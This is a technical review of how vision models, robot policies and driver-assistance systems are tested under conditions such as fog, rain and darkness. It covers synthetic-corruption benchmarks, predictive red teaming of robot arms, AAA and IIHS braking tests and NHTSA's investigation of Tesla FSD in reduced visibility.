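In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace tags with hypotheses in ordinary language. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", drawing on general knowledge and descriptions of the dataset. A vision-language model then estimates, for each object, the probability that the condition holds. The method keeps a hypothesis only if the tested model's error rate rises with that probability. It accepted a hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks, rejected one about very distant cars because their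 errors showed no steady trend, and left one about cars hidden by trees undecided for lack of examples.

To build a benchmark, three experts examined the errors of several detectors and a segmentation model on more than 12,000 images and defined 42 failure modes. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these modes. Methods that sort errors into failure modes are usually scored by Precision@10, the share of a method's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the failure mode. On the detectors' errors, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 scored 0.63. On the top five examples, the two nearly tied, at 0.78 and 0.77.

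GH-ESD also produced far fewer candidates than HiBug2. Of its 102 hypotheses, 74% were related to a failure mode that the experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. With thousands of combinations, some will have high error rates by chance alone. If a detector fails on 10% of objects regardless of their tags, and every combination has 10 objects, about 47 of the 3,666 will show an error rate of 40% or more.

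These comparisons probably make GH-ESD look better than it would in real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed the method's hypotheses and judged whether they matched the experts'. Zhang and colleagues also removed every error outside the defined failure modes from the benchmark, whereas a tester's own data would contain many such errors. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, while those from the dataset alone scored 0.21, so the method does rely largely on a list of suspected failure modes, which a language model writes.

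Testers of vision-language models can search over questions as well as images. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a second model to ask questions about pictures, adapting to the tested model's replies to draw out wrong answers. Like adaptive stress testing, this method looks for failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

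### A shared condition is not yet a cause

None of these methods can show that the condition in the description caused the failure. "Taken at night", "with motion blur" and "with underexposure" all counted as failure conditions on ACDC, and long exposures in the dark make blur more likely. Another was "with rail track on the road". The tracks themselves may cause the errors, or they may run through busy streets that are difficult for other reasons. More photographs of the same kind would make the association more certain but would not separate these explanations.

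Retraining gives slightly stronger evidence. After finding that detectors had trouble with bicycles partly hidden by people, Zhang and colleagues gave such images more weight in training. Faster R-CNN's average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. The description was clearly useful, but the extra weight also went to everything else in those pictures, such as crowds, riders and busy streets. Testing whether hiding part of the bicycle causes the errors requires moving the person aside and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged, which is simple in a renderer but seldom possible in a photograph.

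## Checks of altered images against real conditions

Finding where a detector fails in artificial fog is useful only if the detector also fails there in real fog. Few studies have checked this directly. 3DB recreated some rendered scenes in a studio but varied only the position and pose of the objects, and Li and colleagues have not tested whether ALONSO's boundaries hold in natural weather. Most of the evidence is on the easier question of whether models that do well on altered images also do well on real ones.

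### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. In their example, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test images to 75% on a changed set, and a second classifier's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still 1 point more accurate on the changed set, but it has lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

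They therefore measured how far a classifier's accuracy on the changed set exceeds what its standard accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard images and acc₂ is the accuracy on the changed set. β(acc₁) is the typical accuracy on the changed set for ordinary models with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line, on a transformed scale, to the results of 78 models trained without any special effort to make them robust. Suppose the line predicts 68% for the classifier with an acc₁ of 80%, and 80% for the one with an acc₁ of 90%. The effective robustness of the two classifiers is then 7 points and −4 points, respectively.

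A shift is synthetic if someone edited the images, and natural if the images are unmodified but come from a different source. The main natural shift in the study was ImageNetV2, a test set that three of the same researchers had earlier helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among models trained for robustness or on extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation.

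Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One network trained on 300 million images scored slightly lower on ImageNetV2 than its accuracy on the original ImageNet would predict.

This is good evidence against treating a corruption score as a general measure of robustness, but it is little evidence about fog, because ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs rather than images of bad weather. There was also very little effective robustness on it to predict, since the highest value that Taori and colleagues give for an accurate model is 2.1 points. They left open whether particular corruptions might predict particular shifts. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, although training on them did not make models noticeably more robust to the natural shifts.

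### Choosing the corruptions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found that the choice of corruptions matters. They started with 40 and identified which overlap, meaning that training a network on either makes it more robust to the other. This gave six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then drew thousands of benchmarks at random from the categories and tested 21 models on them and, for comparison, on five natural datasets, which included sketches, artworks and objects seen from odd angles.

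| Corruptions in the benchmark | Mean correlation with the natural datasets |
|---|---|
| Three from each of two categories | 0.67 |
| One from each of six categories | 0.72 |
| Three from each of six categories | 0.75 |

The first two benchmarks in the table are the same size, so the gain from one to the other comes from variety. Balance between categories also helped. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions so that some categories had many more than others, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

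ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. The largest gap was on the artworks, where the broad selections reached 0.71 and these two older benchmarks only 0.44 to 0.57. On ImageNetV2, however, the older benchmarks predicted better, at 0.86 to 0.92 compared with 0.79 for the broad selections.

The choice of measure helps explain why those figures for ImageNetV2 differ so much from Taori and colleagues' 0.24. Laugros and colleagues correlated plain drops in accuracy, so part of the correlation may reflect how accurate the models were to begin with. They describe the models' standard accuracies as comparable, but the set runs from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101. Testers who don't know what conditions a model will meet should still prefer a broad and balanced set of corruptions, but those concerned with a particular condition, such as fog, need evidence about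 that condition.

### Synthetic corruptions and real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They compared the models' scores on Cityscapes images altered by ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity 3 to their scores on ACDC's photographs of real bad weather.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
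|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic snow predicted real snow well, even though the two look quite different to a person. Synthetic fog predicted real fog poorly, and frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted it better. A corruption may therefore not predict the condition it is named after. The results for fog and night are not very surprising, since ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance and its brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

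Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers no longer need to photograph bad conditions. They compared raw scores, so a model that is better at segmentation in general will tend to do well on both synthetic and real images. The correlation also reflects only how models compare with one another. If every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would be perfect, but a capability boundary drawn from the synthetic scores would still be badly wrong. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which used generated images, makes the more modest claim that such images help to assess models' relative robustness, especially when the real conditions are very unlike the training data.

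A direct check would run one fixed detector on clear photographs of a place with artificial weather added and on photographs of the same place in real weather, then compare the failures. Li and colleagues point to a suitable dataset, CATS-V2V, which has ten drives at each of ten locations in varying weather and light.

### How realistic edited weather looks

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) examined the altered images themselves in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*. They used six tools to add fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC. Two tools, imgaug and albumentations, are software libraries that apply fixed rules, such as lowering the contrast to imitate fog. The other four are generative models that edit an image according to a written instruction.

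Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) served as a jury. Each compared the original and edited images side by side and accepted the edit only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged, apart from anything the weather would naturally hide. The jury also judged real photographs of each condition.

| Tool | Accepted, all conditions | Accepted, fog | Accepted, night |
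|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 86% | 92% | 84% |
| Flux Kontext | 63% | 74% | 18% |
| imgaug | 26% | 62% | 16% |
| albumentations | 24% | 64% | 13% |
| Real photographs | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Qwen's edits scored about as well as real photographs, but the comparison is rough. The jury saw each real photograph alone and judged only the weather. Ruck and colleagues also suggest that the edits may show heavier weather than the real photographs, some of which were taken in light rain or patchy snow.

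They did not compare the jury's verdicts with people's. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 44% of the edits, while the other two jurors accepted 72% and 76%. The four generative models ranked in the same order whichever jurors were counted, so the results are more useful for choosing a model than for deciding whether its images are realistic enough.

As a second measure, Ruck and colleagues computed how far the edits lay from real bad-weather photographs in the vector spaces of CLIP and DINOv3. The generative models also did better on this measure, but it had a weakness at night. Some almost completely black pictures from Flux lay closer to real night photographs than convincing edits with street lamps and headlights did.

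### Why fog edits and night edits fail differently

Ruck and colleagues then had language models sort the jury's written reasons for rejecting edits. The remaining 1–2% of reasons in each row below were unclear.

| Condition | Unrealistic only | Content changed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Rain | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Night | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Snow | 70% | 12% | 16% |

Fog is easy to imitate roughly because haze doesn't move any objects. When a fog edit failed, the haze was usually at fault. In one example from albumentations, the haze was an even white layer, nearly as thick over the foreground as over distant buildings. To simulate night or snow, a tool must redo almost every surface in the picture, adding new light sources or covering roads and roofs with snow, so it can hide or alter something in many more places.

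The choice of tool also explains much of the difference. Based on the published counts, Flux produced about 72% of the night failures with both defects, and albumentations produced about 87% of the snow failures with both defects. Flux tended to make the scene too dark to read, and albumentations to bleach it.

The best generative models had the opposite weakness. Two thirds of the reasons for rejecting Qwen's edits concerned changed content alone. In one rejected edit, the fog was convincing, but a black car and a white van in the middle of the road had disappeared.

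An unrealistic edit leaves the labels correct but makes the task harder or easier than it should be. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres lets through about 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away, but only 22% from one 50 metres away. An edit that adds an even layer of fog, letting through 50% of the light everywhere, makes the near car harder to see than it should be and the far car easier. The tester will expect too many misses close to the vehicle and too few at a distance, where the vehicle still has time to stop.

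When an edit changes what an image shows, the labels become wrong. Suppose a set of photographs has 100 labelled cars, the edits remove five, and the detector finds 70 of the remaining 95. Its true recall is 74%, but the tester records 70%. If an edit adds a car, the detector's correct box counts as a false positive. Pettersen and Zhu's first failure coefficient needs no labels, but these edits distort it too, because the detector's output changes when a car is removed.

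A plain filter may be safer than a generative model for tests that depend on labels. The jury never rejected an imgaug picture for changed content alone. It found that Qwen had changed the content in roughly 3.5% of its judgements, which is enough to move a detector whose score is close to a pass mark across it.

### Clear2Fog

Synthetic fog that looks real to people may affect a detector differently from real fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, built Clear2Fog, a program that adds fog of a chosen visibility using the same optical model as Foggy Cityscapes. It estimates distances from the photograph itself. Earlier programs often gave fog a blue or green tint, so Clear2Fog keeps it grey, within a brightness range taken from more than 2,000 real foggy photographs.

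Twenty-two people compared Clear2Fog's pictures with those of an older synthetic dataset, Multifog KITTI, and preferred Clear2Fog's in 93% of 440 comparisons. However, Clear2Fog's method did not produce better detectors. In a controlled comparison, Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on each kind of synthetic fog and then on real foggy photographs. The mean average precision (mAP) was 0.272 with Clear2Fog's method and 0.279 with the older one, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

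In the main experiment, the researchers trained Faster R-CNN on about 270,000 daytime photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, in three versions. They then tested it on 1,140 photographs of real fog from another dataset, without training on any of them.

| Training images | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.065 |
| Synthetic fog, visibility 150 m | 0.063 |
| Synthetic fog, visibility 50–300 m | 0.059 |

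Training on synthetic fog gave no advantage over training on clear images. The same was true of Multifog KITTI, where both versions scored about 0.060. All these scores are far below the 0.255 that detectors trained on real photographs from the same foggy dataset reached on its test portion. This is probably because differences in camera, place and labelling lowered the scores far more than the fog did, and those differences may have hidden a small benefit from the synthetic fog.

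The result bears only indirectly on testing. Synthetic fog is useful in training only if what a detector learns from it carries over to real fog. In a test, the detector is already trained, and the synthetic fog only has to make it fail where real fog would. Crude fog could do that and still be poor training material. A tester would want a comparison of one detector's failures in real and synthetic fog of the same visibility, which Mohamed and Huang did not make.

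A detector can learn the peculiarities of the program that added fog to its training images. If the developer then tests it on images from the same program, its score may rise without the detector doing any better on a foggy road.

### Why a severity of 0.7 is not a visibility

Pettersen and Zhu report a score of 0.70 for Faster R-CNN in fog, but an engineer can't tell how far one could see in that fog, because its strength is only a software setting.

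Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, show that severity settings differ widely between programs. They collected 59 ways of degrading an image from three sources and classified each by its cause (the environment, the camera's optics and sensor, image processing or transmission) and its visible effect. They then applied each one to 5,000 COCO photographs at five severities and measured how much it changed the picture. At severity 3, the change was barely measurable in some programs and severe in others. Two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" use different scales for it.

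The severity steps were uneven even within ImageNet-C. By a standard measure of structural change, going from fog severity 3 to 4 altered the image only about a fifth as much as going from 2 to 3. Frost was weaker at severity 4 than at severity 3 on two of the three measures.

The strength of an even white layer can't be converted into a visibility in metres, because no single fog would match the whole picture. Suppose a setting of 0.7 means that the layer hides 70% of the light from everything in the picture. Real fog would hide that much of the light from a car 10 metres away at a visibility of about 25 metres, and from a car 50 metres away at a visibility of about 124 metres.

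A fog scale that accounts for distance can be converted to a visibility in metres. In Li and colleagues' images, a fog strength of 0.7 corresponds to a visibility of 71 metres if the estimated distances are right. Mohamed and Huang tested Depth Pro, the depth program they use, on KITTI and found an average error of about 15%. If a car is placed 15% too far away, it looks as it would in fog 15% denser, with a visibility of 87 metres instead of the 100 the tester asked for.

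To calibrate the scale properly, a tester would measure visibility in real fog with an instrument, photograph objects at known distances, and adjust the program until its pictures show the same loss of contrast. The tester would then run the same detector on real and artificial fog at each visibility and compare the scores. Becker and colleagues' measurements can't replace this, because they require a clean copy of the identical image, which nobody has for a photograph taken in natural fog. Other conditions are harder to calibrate. Rain is measured in millimetres per hour, but its effect on a picture also depends on the exposure time. At night, the picture depends on the camera's settings and every lamp in the scene.

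*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, uses an easier check. It selects two image statistics that distinguish real rain from clear weather, and two that do the same for snow. At each synthetic severity level, these statistics must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their values in real photographs. This rules out absurd settings but does not tie any setting to a physical unit, and synthetic images can match real ones on two statistics while differing in many other ways.

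### Predictive red teaming

The most direct test of prediction comes from robotics. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how often a robot arm would fail in new conditions before anyone set those conditions up. They tested two policies of different design, each a network that turns camera images into movements. Both had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations on a table with a pink covering, and each succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions.

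It is hard to guess which changes will make such a policy fail. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

Their method, RoboART, has the following steps:

1. An image-editing model changes real camera views according to an instruction, such as adding a person near the table. It makes four versions of each view.
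2. A vision-language model picks the version that best matches the instruction, or discards the view if none does.
3. An anomaly detector measures how far each edited view lies from normal views in the policy's internal representation.
4. The share of edited views that are not flagged as anomalous becomes the predicted success rate.

The threshold for an anomaly is set from the policy's known success rate under normal conditions. If that rate is 65%, about 35% of normal views should count as anomalous. If 90 of 100 views with a changed table height then exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%. The method assumes that a policy fails about as often as its views are anomalous. It needs access to the policy's internal activity, so it isn't a black-box test.

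Majumdar and colleagues then created twelve conditions physically: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table, and a different table height. They ran each policy at least 20 times in each condition, for more than 500 trials in all.

| Policy | Rank correlation, predicted and real | Average gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, with a motion planner | 0.8 | 0.10 |
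| Plain diffusion policy | 0.7 | 0.19 |

Majumdar and colleagues describe these gaps as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per condition. That is a fair description of the hybrid policy's gap. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials will be off by about 9 percentage points on average, so even a perfect forecast would show a gap of nearly 0.10. The diffusion policy's gap is about twice as large, so much of it must be real forecasting error.

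A gap of 0.19 is small enough for deciding what to test or fix first, but too large for approving a robot for use. A forecast of 60% could correspond to a true rate of 41% or 79%, and the error will be larger than average for some conditions. The rank correlations support using the forecasts to set priorities, though with only twelve conditions, a measured correlation of 0.7 could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

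Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was forecast to do worst (blue light, a blue table and the changed height) and trained the policy further. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lights and table colours for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

Some of the error comes from the edited images, which changed the colour of the light but not the shadows and could show an added object in inconsistent positions across the overhead and wrist cameras. But the anomaly detector was no more accurate on real photographs of the new conditions, where the average gaps were 0.20 and 0.21. Those forecasts were noisier because they used about 20 images per condition instead of 100, but they suggest that better editing alone would not eliminate the error, since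 a view can be unusual for a policy without making it fail. Edited images also can't capture changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object.

A later system runs the policy in simulation instead of using an anomaly detector. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model starts from an edited picture and generates what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, so the tester can watch the policy succeed or fail without reading its internal activity. The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and checked the forecasts as part of more than 1,600 robot trials. For their best policy, the simulator correctly forecast that extra toys on the table would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Forecast and real success rates had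 a correlation of 0.86, though over only four kinds of change. The forecast rates were consistently too low, so the simulator was more useful for ranking conditions than for finding when a policy stops meeting a requirement.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between forecast and real success rates for six policies. This is a much easier test, because the video model received the movements each policy had made in the real session and only had to predict how they would end. The sessions also did not test the policies under deliberately changed conditions.

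## Track tests and crash investigations of driving systems

Anyone without access to a car's software can only observe how the whole car behaves. On a test track, the tester drives towards a soft dummy without braking and records whether the car stops itself in time. The car passes if it doesn't hit anything, so the result depends on the radar, the brakes and the program that decides when to brake, as well as on the vision model. Every run takes time and may damage the car, so these tests have far fewer runs than image tests have images. Crash investigations start from failures on public roads, where no tester sets the conditions.

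### Automatic braking in simulated rain

*Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) describes tests that AAA, the American motoring organisation, ran on 2020-model crossovers. Each had automatic emergency braking, which should stop the car if the driver fails to react to an obstacle. A pump in the cargo area sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen in front of the camera while the wipers ran. The driver drove towards a stationary dummy car at 25 or 35 mph and left the braking to the system.

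AAA planned four dry runs and then four rain runs for each car at each speed, but ended a series early if the first two collisions were hard enough to risk damage.

| Car | Speed | Collisions, dry | Collisions, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Buick Enclave | 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
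| Toyota RAV4 | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AAA reported collisions in 17% of the rain runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. In the dry, it reported none at 25 mph and 17% at 35 mph. AAA calculated the 17% for rain by dividing two collisions by the 12 planned runs, but only ten took place, so the figure should be 20%. All of the increase in rain came from the Toyota. The Buick hit the dummy more often in the dry.

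The Toyota detected the dummy even in the rain. At 25 mph, it warned the driver at an average of 78 feet in the rain and 76 feet in the dry. In the first rain run, it began to brake at the usual distance, 58 feet, but hit the dummy at 11.7 mph. In the second, it did not brake until it was 24 feet away. The track was dry throughout, so a slippery road can't explain the collisions. The system may have detected the dummy and then lost it, but measurements from outside the software can't confirm that.

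At 35 mph, the Toyota stopped less than 10 inches from the dummy in every dry test. A very slight loss of braking would therefore account for two of its three collisions in the rain, which had impact speeds of 4 mph or less. The third was at 22.1 mph.

The spray left the radar, the road and the air in front of the car clear, which made the test easier than a real storm. But a litre a minute on a windscreen doesn't correspond to any particular rainfall in millimetres per hour, and it may leave more water on the glass than ordinary rain does, which would have made the test harder.

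Rain impaired lane keeping more than braking. In 11 of 16 rain runs at 45 mph, the car crossed a lane marking. Radar can't detect paint on a flat road, so lane keeping depends on the camera. A fourth car, the Volkswagen Tiguan, left its lane in all four rain runs. AAA excluded it from the braking results after learning that its automatic braking used radar alone. The Toyota left its lane in two of four rain runs, but also in one of four dry runs. Dirt and dead insects on the windscreen had much less effect than water and caused no collisions at either speed.

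### What so few runs can establish

The Hyundai's four runs without a collision in the rain at 35 mph are weak evidence of safety. They are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence (using the exact form of the rule of three).

The pooled figures also do not show that rain makes collisions more common. At 35 mph, AAA recorded six collisions in 24 runs, four of them in the rain. If rain made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the six collisions in rain runs about 32% of the time.

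The result for the Toyota alone is much stronger. Over both speeds, it hit the dummy in five of six rain runs and in none of eight dry runs. If the five collisions had fallen at random among the 14 runs, all of them would have been in the rain only 0.3% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the Toyota was singled out as the worst of three cars after the results were known, and because AAA always did the rain runs last. The test is still good evidence that water on the windscreen disrupted this Toyota's braking, but it provides almost no evidence about how often cars in general fail in rain.

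### Pedestrian braking at night and reflective clothing

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether street lighting and conspicuous clothing help a car to brake for a pedestrian in the dark. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. Three 2023 cars approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

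- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams, except in two extra conditions with high beams and black clothing.

| Car | Trials | Share with a collision | Average cut in speed |
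|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

The Mazda hit the mannequin slightly more often than the Honda, but it braked harder before impact. A 41% cut in speed leaves a car with about a third of its original kinetic energy, so a test that records only whether a collision occurred would miss this difference.

Reflective strips gave the most worrying result. They make a pedestrian's moving joints visible, which helps human drivers recognise a walking person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down for a mannequin wearing them at any level of lighting. The Honda did not slow down for the reflective jacket either. The Subaru's only collision was also with a mannequin wearing the strips. A single rule such as "more visible is safer" would poorly predict the Mazda's average speed reductions with low beams.

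| Clothing | No lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | About 34% | About 34% | About 34% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may break the figure into separate pieces, so the software no longer recognises a complete person. Two of the three cars had radar, so at least one of the two that failed had it, and it evidently did not solve the problem. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, but on bright fluorescent material, which the study did not test.

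The researchers ran at most three trials of each condition and stopped after two if both gave the same clear result, so a lower total means more repeatable behaviour. Each car faced 26 conditions. If every condition had at least two trials, the Subaru needed a third in only one condition, the Honda in three and the Mazda in seven. When behaviour is this consistent, a few trials reveal more about a single condition, because a car that ignores the mannequin twice will probably ignore it again. However, the 167 trials together give far less information than 167 independent tests would. The overall collision rate of 59% applies to this mixture of outfits and lighting, in which half the pedestrians wore reflective clothing, and not to an ordinary night on the road.

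In later tests, AAA also found that such clothing has unpredictable effects. AASHTO Journal's news item *AAA* reports that these ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection when the pedestrian wore the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews. It also reports that the tested cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from zero in 2019, which shows how quickly old results go out of date.

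### Night tests in ratings and regulations

Safety ratings give carmakers a reason to improve in the conditions the ratings test. When IIHS added darkness to its pedestrian ratings, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade, and more than half earned the lowest grade or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018. The US rule on automatic braking, as issued in 2024, requires cars to brake for pedestrians in both darkness and daylight.

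Bad weather is harder to standardise than darkness. A tester can switch off the lights on a covered track, but can't reproduce the same fog on demand. In 2021, AAA noted that most test procedures specified ideal conditions because these make a run easier to repeat.

Kidd and Spivey warn that carmakers may tune their software to the standard dummy, which is designed to look like a person to a car's sensors. They propose varying the dummy's clothing.

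### Crash records with a control group

Track tests show what a car does in conditions the tester chose. IIHS researchers used crash records to find out whether braking systems also help on real roads in the dark. Kidd and Spivey cite an earlier analysis in which pedestrian braking cut police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but gave no benefit on unlit roads at night. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* combined evidence from crash records with track tests of eight small SUVs in full darkness, each with high beams and then with low beams.

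Crash records do not include trips that ended safely. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), from a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, therefore uses some of the crashes as a control group. Automatic braking should prevent a car from striking the one in front, but it should have little effect on whether the car is struck from behind. The cars that were struck from behind therefore give a rough picture of which cars were on the road.

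Suppose the records contain the following numbers of cars with and without automatic braking.

| Road surface | Struck from behind, with / without | Struck the car in front, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 500 / 500 | 300 / 600 |
| Snow | 50 / 50 | 40 / 50 |

The control group suggests that equal numbers of the two kinds of car were on the road. On dry roads, the cars with automatic braking caused half as many of these crashes as the others, but in snow they caused four fifths as many. Their share of the striking cars therefore rose from 33% to 44%, which PARTS would call overrepresentation in snow, even though they still caused fewer crashes there than the cars without the system.

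PARTS applied this kind of comparison to 495,253 front-to-rear crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking were overrepresented on ice, on snow and on mud, sand or gravel, while results for wet and dry roads were similar. About 98% of the crashes happened on dry or wet roads and only 83 on mud, sand or gravel, so the estimate for mud, sand or gravel is very uncertain.

These results provide little evidence about vision, because a car whose camera worked perfectly would also take longer to stop on ice. PARTS lists both lost grip and sensor limits as possible reasons. The records show whether a car had the system but not whether the driver had switched it on, and the study did not adjust for improvements between model years.

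For pedestrian braking, PARTS found no statistically significant link between lighting and the share of equipped cars in 7,447 crashes. This doesn't fit well with the earlier finding about unlit roads. Darkness may still make a difference, since a non-significant result doesn't rule one out and the track tests measured large differences directly. But the PARTS result is a reason not to assume that the effect is as large on the road as on the track.

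### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public inquiry into how a driving system behaves in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD relies on cameras alone to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software called the degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the camera images are no longer clear enough.

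The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to a more thorough engineering analysis. NHTSA's summary closing the preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is concerned about glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust.

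NHTSA alleges that the degradation detection system fails to recognise when the cameras can no longer see the road, or fails to warn the driver in time. The alleged defect is not the loss of visibility itself, which happens to any camera in thick enough dust or strong enough glare. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

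The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla did not claim that it would have prevented any of them.

NHTSA opened the second stage with a document published on the same day and under the same title. In it, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated system as well as the original. The second stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents for analysis. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also did not know which cars had a second change, "direct photon-counting", which Tesla had said in April 2025 would eliminate the effect of glare on the cameras.

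The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report on three further fatal crashes in the federal filings and question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. Their report does not establish that poor visibility contributed to those crashes.

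### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. Several are for the kinds of measurements testers make when evaluating a detector.

| Request | Information that Tesla must supply |
|---|---|
| 2 | Miles driven each month in each driving mode, since July 2024 |
| 7 | The visibility conditions in which FSD stays on, hands over or fails to notice a problem, with the delay before each alert |
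| 8 | The greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| 9 | For each crash, the time between the last visibility alert and the impact |
| 15 | Counts of correct and incorrect results from the software that detects poor visibility, and its decision threshold |

Request 8 separates detection from classification because a system may detect an object before it can identify it. For conditions that vary in strength, NHTSA also asks for a physical measurement, such as visibility range or fog density. With enough of these measurements, an engineer could draw a boundary map in metres instead of software settings. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data. If it has no comparable data either, it must explain how and why it expects performance to differ from that in clear conditions.

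The counts in request 15 would allow NHTSA to calculate the precision and recall of the warnings. A system that warns at the slightest haze will miss few dangerous situations, but drivers may learn to ignore it. In the letter, NHTSA also asks about a 2024 change that made the "FSD Degraded" alert less intrusive by turning it from red to yellow and removing its chime. It also asks about updates meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards.

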